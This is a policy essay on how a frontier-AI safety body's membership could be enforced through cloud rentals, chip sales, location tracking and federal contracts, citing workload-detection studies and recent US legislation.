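Chips could in principle record how much computing they do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters that would log clock cycles or similar signs of activity, and classifiers that could use measurements from the chips or from network switches. Hardware-backed measurements would give an outsider more confidence that a report came from the machines in question, which matters most when the outsider distrusts the provider as well as the customer.

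Heim and colleagues say that it is not currently possible to check whether a developer ran a particular safety test, or what data it trained on, without access to confidential material. They hope that secure hardware will eventually let developers prove these facts without revealing other confidential material. Until then, a cloud provider can enforce only membership and a compute threshold.

### Telling training from other work

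A non-member could rent 20,000 chips, declare that it will use them to serve an existing model, and train a new one instead. The provider may be able to detect this because training looks different from the outside. To serve a model, a process called inference, a chip runs data forward through it once. In training, the chip also runs a backward pass that works out how each of the model's parameters should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. An optimizer then applies the changes and the cycle repeats. Heim and colleagues expected frontier-scale training to keep tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, exchanging data in regular patterns and communicating little with the outside internet.

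When they wrote, the best classifiers were about 95% accurate on this kind of task. They doubted this accuracy would hold in a commercial data center, because researchers had mostly generated the test workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Two studies from 2026 give better numbers. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine kinds of readings from each chip every second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. None of the readings reveals the customer's code or data, and collecting them does not slow the work. Over 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged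 3.1% of the others. It worked nearly as well with five seconds of data as with thirty. A classifier fitted to one kind of data-center chip was consistently more than 90% accurate on other kinds, which is useful because suppliers release new chips so often.

Even with a 3.1% false alarm rate, most alarms can be wrong if few customers are lying. Training made up 62% of the runs in the study, and a provider would probably face a different mix. Suppose it checks 1,000 large rentals, all declared as something other than training, and ten of the customers are lying. At the study's error rates, it would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 30 honest customers, so only one alarm in four would be correct. The provider could set a stricter threshold and accept that it will miss some training, or it could watch for longer before acting, which helps if the errors are partly random. Either way, an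 alarm justifies questioning the customer and perhaps an inspection, but not switching off the machines.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their own classifier. Over five rounds they wrote 20 families of disguised training, retrained the classifier on 19 of them, and tested it on the one it had not seen. Average accuracy was 95.2% on disguises designed without knowledge of the classifier and 92.2% when disguises designed with that knowledge were included. Five of the 20 families kept detection under 90%, and accuracy on the hardest disguised work ranged from 43% to 87%. All of the hardest cases ran on a single chip. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that ran on several chips, which is encouraging for this purpose because nobody trains a frontier model on one chip. But the largest machines in the study had eight chips, and a frontier run uses thousands of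 times as many. How well the method works on a cluster of that size is not yet known.

Those results assume that the readings have not been falsified. A cloud provider can trust its readings because a tenant controls only its own software. A company that owns its chips also controls the hardware and could falsify the readings, unless the chips had tamper-proof monitoring built in. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore measured electrical power from outside the chip, which an observer can do without the operator's cooperation. On one Nvidia H200, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using models the classifier had not seen before. The optimizer's update at the end of each cycle made training especially easy to recognize. They also tested four disguises. This method would suit an inspector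 visiting a developer's own data center better than a cloud provider, which already has the readings.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as developers spend more compute after the main training run and when models are in use. In reinforcement learning, for example, developers have a model produce many answers and then adjust it according to their quality, so much of the computation in the training run is inference. A cloud provider monitoring such a run would see both patterns, and if a rule exempted inference, the provider would have to guess how much of the run counted.

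A simpler rule would require membership for anyone who rents more than a set amount of compute, whatever the use. Providers could enforce it using only their billing records. However, firms that only serve other companies' models, or run very large scientific simulations, would have to join a body designed for frontier developers or apply for an exemption. Exemptions seem manageable because so few customers rent at this scale, and I expect them to cause fewer mistakes than relying on a classifier to police customers with billions at stake.

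### Split orders and pooled records

A customer can also stay under the threshold at each provider by splitting its orders. If it runs 4 × 10²⁵ operations with each of three providers, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but none of them sees a frontier run. Banks call the equivalent practice structuring, in which a client splits one large payment to avoid an automatic report. Seferis and Fist argued in 2025 that regulators can detect split training, but Rahman and Tajdari point out that the argument depends on each provider correctly classifying the work on its own machines.

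Someone must then add up the records from different providers. Providers could report every customer whose use exceeds a level well below the membership threshold, and a central office could total the reports by beneficial owner. If reporting started at 10²⁵ operations, a customer would have to split a run of 10²⁶ among at least 11 providers to hide it. Few firms sell that much compute, so the low reporting level would make this difficult. The office would still depend on the ownership checks, because a customer could otherwise split the run among 11 shell companies at one provider.

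The supervising agency is better placed to hold these records than the providers, because usage data reveals when a developer is training and on what scale, and some providers compete with their customers. Exchanging such data among rivals would also raise antitrust questions, on which Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance. Pooling the records won't help with providers that send no reports, such as foreign clouds outside the arrangement.

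### What became of the legal attempts

In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would have required American providers of rented computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal was based on President Trump's January 2021 executive order against foreign hackers and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Providers would also have had to report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. This reporting duty would have applied if the provider knew of the training or was aware of a high probability of it, and willful blindness would have counted as awareness, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*.

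The bureau received 522 comments. Some commenters feared that honest developers would move to foreign clouds to avoid the checks, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) agreed with the aim but objected that collecting and sharing customer records would create new privacy risks and weaken American providers against foreign ones. Feldgoise and Dohmen, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks but advised the bureau to delay the monitoring of AI training until allies agreed to matching rules.

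The rule seems to have gone no further. Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reporting duty but not for the identity checks. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a tracker of technology regulation, lists no action after the consultation closed on April 29, 2024. A summary of the trade rules on the department's 2026 agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does not list the proposal as pending, completed or withdrawn.

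California came closer. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill is best known for its duties on developers, but it also placed duties on anyone operating a computing cluster, which it defined as networked machines capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 100,000 chips at the speed used above, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. Before a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator would have had to:

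- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer connected, with dates and times;
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run its models.

These duties covered American as well as foreign customers, which makes them a closer precedent for a membership condition than the federal proposal. However, they included no list of approved customers, and the operator could serve anyone it had identified. In September 2025, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which regulates frontier developers but leaves out the duties on cluster operators.

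The federal government has since returned to the subject through export controls. From 2009 it held that renting out computing power is not an export and so was not subject to those controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On November 19, 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that position. The new rule requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the sender knows that the data center will provide significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is based in one of those countries. A data center that later takes on such customers also needs a license, and those already serving them have 90 days to get one.

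"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip capacity, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Nvidia H100 rates nearly 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, which would need more than four years at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule counts linked data centers together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's work among its own sites. Because the threshold is based on capacity rather than use, a data center can apply it on the day the customer signs.

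This is now the strongest American law on who may rent compute, and it shows that the government considers ownership checks on cloud customers feasible. But it depends on where the customer is based and works through licenses for exported chips, so an American developer that refused to join a safety body could still rent from an American data center. The pending Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau control remote access directly, but only access by foreign persons. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was waiting for a Senate vote when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) appeared on July 30. A membership condition for domestic customers would need a new statute.

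### Which developers rent

Such a statute would affect some leading developers much more than others. The companies announced the contracts below in the second half of 2025, and later deals may have changed the balance. Because the contracts are in dollars and run for years, readers can't tell from them what share of its compute each firm rents.

| Developer | Main sources of compute | Would a condition on rentals bind it? |
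|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents, with commitments of $250 billion to Microsoft and $38 billion to Amazon | Yes |
| Anthropic | Rents from Amazon and Google, with $30 billion committed to Microsoft; plans $50 billion of data centers with the cloud firm Fluidstack | Yes, though perhaps less over time |
| Meta | Mostly its own data centers; up to $14.2 billion committed to the cloud firm CoreWeave | In part |
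| xAI | Mostly its own clusters in Memphis | Hardly |
| Google | Its own data centers and its own chips; also sells cloud services | No, unless the rule counts internal use |

In the invented example, a developer joined the safety body only if it rented more than about 31% of its compute. OpenAI and Anthropic probably rent well above that share, and Google rents well below it. A condition on cloud rentals alone would therefore put the most pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, which have signed the White House Accord and called for regulation, and the least on Google, which has its own chips, data centers and cloud customers.

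In the two founding papers, Egan and Heim left open whether "compute provider" should include a company's in-house machines, and Heim and colleagues argued that it should, so that a developer could not avoid the rules by calling its usage internal. That definition is easy to write but hard to enforce, because Google's data center division would have to refuse to serve Google DeepMind. A division can't independently check the company that owns it, so the duty would amount to a direct order to Google to join the safety body, and the government would have to enforce it with inspections and fines. External power measurements of the kind Gargiulo and Kulp tested might help the inspectors.

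Some arrangements fall between owning and renting, as when a developer owns chips in someone else's building or leases a whole data center that another firm operates. A workable definition would put the duty on whoever can cut off the machines, whatever the contract calls the parties.

Even when developers rent computing power, a provider that has promised years of capacity can't simply stop serving a customer that leaves the safety body. A statute requiring the provider to stop would normally excuse it from the contract, because a contract can't oblige a company to break the law. A provider acting on its own policy would need a clause in its terms of service that allowed the refusal, and a customer worth tens of billions of dollars has the bargaining power to get that clause removed.

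### A levy on the same bills

The levy that Thomas proposed in July would be a percentage of compute spending, and compute providers would pass it on to their customers. The statute would set upper and lower bounds, so that the industry could not underfund the body and the body could not grow without limit. The body would set its own budget within those bounds, subject to the supervising agency's approval.

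The levy rate could be very low. If providers sold $200 billion of compute a year (an invented figure), a 0.1% levy would raise $200 million, enough to pay 200 engineers the $1 million a year that Thomas uses as his benchmark. A developer renting $2 billion of compute would contribute $2 million, compared with the $50 million in fees assumed in the earlier example.

The levy also makes joining more attractive, because outsiders avoid a membership fee but everyone who rents compute pays the levy. If the levy replaced the $50 million fee, the cost of joining would fall from $283 million to $233 million. The owner of a data center would still choose not to join.

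Two objections to the levy seem fair. A hospital that rents a few chips to analyze scans would help pay for the supervision of companies it has nothing to do with, though at 0.1% the charge would be small. The more serious objection is that a developer with its own data centers doesn't buy computing power from itself, so if the levy applied only to sales, Google would pay on its cloud business and nothing on the machines that train its own models. Thomas does not say how he would count those machines. The agency could meter chip-hours in private data centers and charge for them at a standard price, but it would then need the same access to those buildings as it would to enforce the membership condition.

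For rented machines, the records required for the levy and the membership condition would overlap. The levy requires each provider to declare its compute sales, and the membership condition requires it to declare its large customers. A provider that hid a non-member's training run would also have to leave perhaps $2 billion of revenue out of its levy return, or explain to an auditor where the money came from.

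## Chip suppliers as enforcers

A developer that runs its own data centers can ignore a rule about renting compute, but it still needs a chip supplier. It also has to keep buying, because the leading developers add compute so fast that last year's chips soon make up a small part of the total. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated OpenAI's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total rated speed. It estimated that OpenAI used about 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A rival that matched OpenAI at the end of 2023 and obtained no more chips would have had about a seventeenth of OpenAI's compute two years later.

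A membership condition on chip sales would put pressure on xAI and Meta, which own most of their machines and mainly use Nvidia chips. Google would be the hardest to pressure this way because it designs its own chips.

### Where the condition could attach

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026). AMD and China's Huawei have much smaller shares. Many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporting countries jointly control has between 6 and 59, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024).

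The buyers are concentrated too. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI also notes Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue. If those customers are similar in size, Nvidia would lose at least a tenth of that revenue by refusing to sell to one of them. Although a regulator would have few sellers to watch, each seller would therefore have a strong reason to get around the rule.

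A chip can pass through several firms between the factory and the data center, and each firm knows something different about where the chip will end up.

| Point in the chain | Examples | What the firm knows about the final user | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | TSMC | Little, unless the user designed the chip | Sits in Taiwan and sells to designers |
| Designer | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Who the largest customers are | Google's use of its own chips is not a sale |
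| Server maker | Dell, Supermicro | Who ordered the machines | More firms to supervise |
| Reseller | Distributors, second-hand dealers | Who the next buyer is | Anyone can set one up |

The chip designer seems best placed to carry the main duty to check buyers. Nvidia knows its big customers well and would easily notice an order large enough for frontier training. But many chips reach their users inside another company's servers, so each later seller would also need a duty to check its buyer.

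Google needs separate treatment because it relies mostly on chips of its own design, called TPUs. It owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, and TPUs provide almost 4 million of those. Google pays outside partners such as Broadcom to supply TPUs, and TSMC manufactures them, so a statute could treat delivery to Google as a sale. But Google uses TPUs for its ordinary products and rents them to cloud customers, so blocking delivery because Google DeepMind had left the safety body would harm those businesses too. An American statute would also need Taiwan's cooperation, or American export rules that apply abroad, to bind TSMC, so ordering Google to join the body seems simpler.

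Google is also starting to sell its TPUs to outside companies, with Anthropic among the buyers in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. If the membership condition applied to chip designers, Google would have to decide whether a direct competitor could receive its next delivery. That decision should therefore be based on a public register rather than Google's judgment.

Wherever the duty falls, the rule needs a lower limit, because a university that buys eight chips can't train a frontier model with them. Belfield would limit how many advanced chips a firm may accumulate if it rejects oversight. A buyer's total holdings are a better basis for the limit than the size of a single order, but no seller can see them, so someone would have to keep a registry of who owns which chips. Belfield's plan for an international agreement begins with a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique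 identity, and later adds records of each change of owner and random audits.

### What a sale leaves out of reach

Unlike a cloud provider, a chip seller can enforce the membership requirement only at the time of sale. If a developer joins the safety body, takes delivery of 100,000 chips and then resigns, the seller can refuse only future orders.

A bigger gap is that conditions on future sales would not prevent training runs on chips already in data centers. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, now part of SpaceX, used the equivalent of 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025. If each H100 is rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, xAI could reach the proposed threshold of 10²⁶ operations in under five days if it used the chips for nothing else. A run ten times larger would take less than seven weeks.

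The same 615,000 H100-equivalents would be of little use for a much larger run. In 2024, Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations possible by 2030 if spending kept rising, and these chips would need about 26 years to complete it. Refusing to sell chips can therefore push a firm out of the leading group over time, but it can't stop the firm from training models that are dangerous by today's standard. If the safety body exists mainly to control a fixed danger, such as help with biological weapons, the chip condition would come too late for firms that already own large clusters.

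An outsider could also buy used chips from other owners. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest belongs to cloud providers and other companies, some of which will replace their chips and sell the old ones. Old chips use more electricity for the same work, but a developer that can't buy new ones may accept that. Owners can also rent out spare capacity, as SpaceX has begun to do for customers including Anthropic and Google. If the membership condition covered chip sales but not rentals, a member could buy chips and lease them to a firm that Nvidia had refused.

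### How long until new sales cover most compute

Suppose the government imposes the condition today and a developer keeps expanding. Let *g* be the factor by which its total compute grows each year, and *r* the share of the old chips it retires each year. After *t* years, the share of its compute that it bought under the condition is

1 − ((1 − r) / g)ᵗ

World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. OpenAI's seventeenfold growth over two years is equivalent to 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, because chips last for several years and most of the stock was shipped in the last two. The slower cases in the table are hypothetical and assume that the developer retires a fifth of its old chips each year.

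| Growth in compute | Old chips retired each year | Time until half is covered | Time until 90% is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 times a year (OpenAI) | None | 6 months | 20 months |
| 3.3 times a year (world) | None | 7 months | 23 months |
| 1.5 times a year | One fifth | 13 months | 3.7 years |
| No growth | One fifth | 3.1 years | 10.3 years |

At current growth rates, the condition would cover most of a developer's compute within a year and nearly all of it within two. This estimate depends almost entirely on growth continuing. If the leading developers come to use most of the world's compute, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on how many chips the industry can make, which could slow that growth.

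The table describes a developer that joins. A developer that stays out can't buy chips under the condition, and the same growth figures can be used to calculate how far it would fall behind its own plans. If it had planned to multiply its compute by 3.3 each year, it would have 30% of its intended compute after one year and 9% after two.

That changes the owner's choice in the earlier invented example, where joining became worthwhile once a developer relied on suppliers for more than about 31% of its compute. If an owner starts with all the chips it needs and its needs grow by a factor of 3.3 a year, it will pass that point in less than four months. If they grow by a factor of 1.5 a year and no chips are retired, it will take 11 months.

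A developer that sees the rule coming can stockpile chips. If its stock doubles every seven months, a year's notice would let it more than triple that stock under its existing plans, and it might bring forward later orders too. The government could respond by covering chips delivered after the announcement, so that anyone who bought them before the rule took effect would have to join the safety body or stop using them. But the rule would then apply to owners as well as sellers, and the government would have to enforce it inside the owners' buildings.

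### Contracts and licenses that outlast the sale

A seller can keep some control by contract. Nvidia could make each buyer promise not to resell or rent chips to non-members, and to obtain the same promise from the next buyer. But a contract binds only those who sign it. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), a case about printer cartridges, the US Supreme Court held that a company's patent rights over an item end when the company sells it, even if the buyer agreed not to resell it. Nvidia could sue a buyer that broke its promise, but it couldn't use its patents to stop the new owner from running the chips.

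Chip suppliers also have leverage through software, because chips need drivers and updates. In 2017 Nvidia changed the license for the drivers of its consumer graphics cards to forbid most use in data centers. A similar license for data center chips could require membership. A developer that broke it would risk a lawsuit or the loss of updates, but a capable developer could run a large cluster on old software for some time. A chip maker could go further and lease its chips, which would let it take them back. Customers that spend billions on hardware would probably resist leasing unless the law made every chip maker do the same.

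Export licenses are stronger than private contracts because breaking their terms is an offense. They can also govern what happens after delivery, as the Commerce Department's November rule on remote access does. The department could in principle add a term requiring that large quantities of compute go only to members of the safety body. This might be the most practical way to make foreign cloud providers apply the condition, since they want to keep receiving chips.

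An American developer doesn't need an export license to buy chips for a data center in Tennessee. Most of the firms the safety body would supervise are in this position. To cover them, Congress would have to create a domestic license or put a legal duty on chip sellers.

Nvidia already attaches conditions to some foreign sales. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Nvidia also visits customers' sites after shipment to check that the chips are still there. The announcement shows that a dominant supplier can make continued monitoring a condition of purchase. But the conditions are part of a program to comply with export controls, and the smaller foreign customers it covers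 have less bargaining power than Meta.

### How location checks work

Fleet Intelligence locates chips using server data and message travel times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In the timing method, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the message has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

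The method fails if someone extracts the secret key, because a machine near the server could then answer in place of a chip on another continent. It is also fairly coarse, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, which relays a Reuters report, describes the aim as finding the country a chip is in. The same report cites two sources saying that Google's parent company tracks its own TPUs in a similar way to protect them from theft.

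*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions that the technique's developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's software covered more than 100,000 data center chips by the end of November 2026, a small share of the millions in use. Its users want to keep buying from Nvidia, so the deployment is weaker evidence of how the check would fare against an owner with the money and motive to defeat it.

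Location data would only partly help enforce a membership condition. A regulator could detect a secret resale if 10,000 chips left the building of the member that bought them. It would miss cases where the member rented the chips to an outsider without moving them, or sold the whole building. To catch those, the regulator would need ownership records and the customer checks that cloud providers would perform.

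Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. If a chip needed a new license every few months, the government could cut off its owner long after the sale, much as a cloud provider can end a rental. Older chips without the feature would keep running. An intruder who gained control of the licensing system could disable a large part of the world's AI computing, and an official could misuse the system.

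### The Chip Security Act in late 2026

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill did not adopt the idea of chips that refuse to start. An early draft avoided any hint of a mandatory "kill switch" and left stronger measures, such as slowing chips remotely, to a later study, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

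The bill has become more flexible since then. The text that reached the House Rules Committee in August 2025 required a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including location signals and periodic on-site audits. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrived.

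Industry groups have opposed the tracking requirement. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence two weeks later makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that the trade groups' position is circular, because they want tracking proven at global scale before anyone is required to deploy it. A better objection, discussed in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export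 control battleground*, is that foreign governments may distrust chips that report their location and buy from someone else.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved the bill and two other measures on chips and China into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three, which was the last approval they needed to enter the package (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed the defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures will probably become law, but the final text had not appeared as of December 4.

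The other two would do more to restrict sales. The AI Overwatch Act would ban exports of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch firm ASML, and give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls.

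None of the three mentions a safety body, and the Chip Security Act's tracking requirement applies only to chips that are sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. An American developer that refused to join could still buy as many chips at home as before. The Act might make a later domestic rule easier to implement, because if Nvidia has to build location checks into the chips it exports, it may find it simpler to put them into all its chips.

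### Chips in exchange for oversight

Several researchers have proposed using access to chips to reward governments for regulating AI. Belfield proposes an international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries' systems for supervising frontier developers. Under a linked "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that member states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and act together to stop non-members from undermining either aim, partly by controlling the supply of chips.

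*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed that an international organization certify whole jurisdictions, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits countries' oversight of air safety. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export specialized chips to them.

In all three plans, the main test is what a country's government does. In the paper's domestic section, Belfield also comes close to a membership condition for firms. Governments would let a company accumulate the chips for a frontier run only if it accepted oversight, and a company that refused would lose "the privilege". But the government itself would provide the oversight, through notice of training runs, security requirements and safety tests. Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending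 on more compute, and accepts that the case weakens if better algorithms or training across many sites make large clusters less important.

Applying the condition to firms instead of countries makes it more precise. A ban on chips for an uncertified country punishes its careful developers along with its reckless ones, and a careful firm can do little except lobby its government. If the condition applies to firms, each developer can regain access by joining the safety body.

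However, a membership condition is harder to enforce on firms than on countries. Countries have borders and customs officers and can't change their legal identity, whereas a firm can buy through a subsidiary, merge with a member, or move its researchers to a new company that has never applied. The supplier would need to check ownership, which cloud providers find difficult, and the safety body would need a rule for members that share chips with an affiliate outside it. A condition on firms also couldn't replace the national regulators that inspect and punish developers under the country schemes.

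The reward for joining also differs. A country that has no advanced chips gains something by joining, and O'Keefe would add a share in the benefits of AI. An American developer can already buy chips, so a membership condition offers it only what it has today. A milder version would give members priority while chips are scarce, as Belfield noted the best ones were. Congress could require chip makers to fill members' orders first. In the invented example, a three-month delay cost the outsider $400 million, more than the $283 million cost of membership, so the delay would be enough to make that developer join. Priority would stop working as an incentive once supply caught up with demand.

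## Federal contracts as a lever

A developer that owns enough chips can do without cloud providers and, for a while, chip sellers, but it may still want the federal government as a customer. Agencies have wide discretion over what they buy, so the executive branch could start making membership a condition of contracts before Congress passed any law. It has less freedom to do this the more the condition concerns how the developer runs the rest of its business rather than the product it is selling.

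### From an order to a signed contract

A statute or an executive order would first require agencies to buy frontier AI only from members of the safety body. The officials who maintain the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the common rulebook for government purchasing, would then turn that requirement into standard wording, normally after publishing a draft for comment. Contracting officers would include the wording in requests for bids and contracts, and each bidder would certify that it was a member.

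The Pentagon's rules on supply chain risk already use both a notice to bidders and a contract clause, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The notice, included in the request for bids, warns that the government may exclude a risky supplier and may rely on secret intelligence to do so. The clause requires the winning bidder to reduce supply chain risk in what it delivers. A membership version of the clause might forbid the contractor to supply, or to use in performing the contract, any frontier model whose developer does not belong to the safety body.

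These steps can happen quickly. On September 9, 2021, President Biden ordered that federal contractors follow pandemic safety rules, which soon required their staff to be vaccinated. By the end of that month, agencies had a contract clause to use while officials prepared the formal rule. A federal judge in Georgia blocked the requirement nationwide on December 7, less than three months after the order.

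Since 1996, federal law has kept new certification requirements out of the common rulebook unless a statute specifically imposes them or the government's head of procurement policy approves a written justification. Presidents have still found certifications attractive because false ones can be penalized under the False Claims Act. A contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. A whistleblower who brings the case usually receives 15% to 30% of the proceeds. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make contractors certify that they ran no illegal diversity programs and agree that the certification was material to payment, which is one of the things the government must prove under the Act.

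These penalties would add little to a membership condition, because any agency could catch a false claim of membership by checking the register. They would add much more to a certificate that a model had passed the required safety tests, because employees may be the only people who know that a developer faked or skipped a test, and the Act would pay them to report it.

### Starting without Congress

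Thomas's proposed voluntary body under the Defense Production Act would also let the administration use federal purchasing as leverage before Congress creates a full self-regulatory organization. After CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, approved the body's standards, agencies would buy only from developers that complied with them. Thomas expects developers to join because the first members would shape norms that would probably remain in place after Congress recognized the body.

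Purchasing rules appeal to the White House because it has few other ways to compel testing. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed the administration's reported plans to vet frontier models before release, and why the executive lacks clear legal authority to require such vetting. A purchasing rule avoids part of that problem because a developer that declines the terms can still release its model to everyone else.

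CAISI's approval matters legally because it leaves the final decision with a government agency instead of a private association. It also makes the condition weaker than compulsory membership. If agencies require only compliance with the standards, a developer could meet them, sell to the government, and leave other companies to fund and run the body. To prevent that, the administration would have to require membership as well, and explain what an agency gains from a developer's membership that it doesn't get from a tested model.

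A purchasing rule that rests on an executive order is also easy to revoke. Biden revoked his contractor vaccination order in May 2023, less than two years after signing it. A developer deciding whether to spend heavily on joining the safety body would have to guess whether the next president would keep the membership requirement.

### What "economy and efficiency" allows

Without a new statute, the president's main authority would be the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. It lets the president set purchasing policies he considers necessary to carry out the Act, whose stated purpose is an economical and efficient system of federal procurement. Presidents have used it to pursue many other aims, and courts have had to decide how closely a policy must relate to that purpose.

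In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), unions challenged an order by President Carter that made companies seeking large federal contracts certify that they followed his voluntary limits on wages and prices. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the order. The judges reasoned that slower inflation among contractors would probably lower the government's own costs, which gave the order a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency. They accepted that an agency might sometimes have to turn down the lowest bidder, but warned that the Act did not give the President unlimited authority.

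In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the same court struck down an order by President Clinton that barred agencies from contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. Clinton had argued that such companies were less productive and less reliable suppliers. Federal labor law gives employers the right to hire permanent replacements, and the court held that the president could not use purchasing to take that right away. It treated the order as an attempt to regulate labor relations across much of the economy.

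The vaccination cases brought the most serious challenge to the broad reading of the Act. Three appeals courts, which cover 10 states in the South and Midwest, ruled against the requirement in 2022 and 2023, in *Georgia v. President*, *Louisiana v. Biden* and *Kentucky v. Biden*. The Kentucky court read the Act as allowing the president to make the government's own purchasing system efficient, but not to make contractors' workforces healthier. The majority in the Louisiana case wanted clearer permission from Congress for such an important rule, which governed employees' personal medical decisions. The Ninth Circuit, on the West Coast, disagreed and upheld the requirement in *Mayes v. Biden* in April 2023, but its decision stopped being precedent after Biden revoked the order.

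A clause limited to the model an agency is buying should pass the test in *Kahn*. Like any buyer, an agency has an interest in whether a model leaks data, fails under attack or behaves differently from its description. One shared set of tests would also cost less than separate tests by every agency. The CAISI version of Thomas's plan fits this reasoning well.

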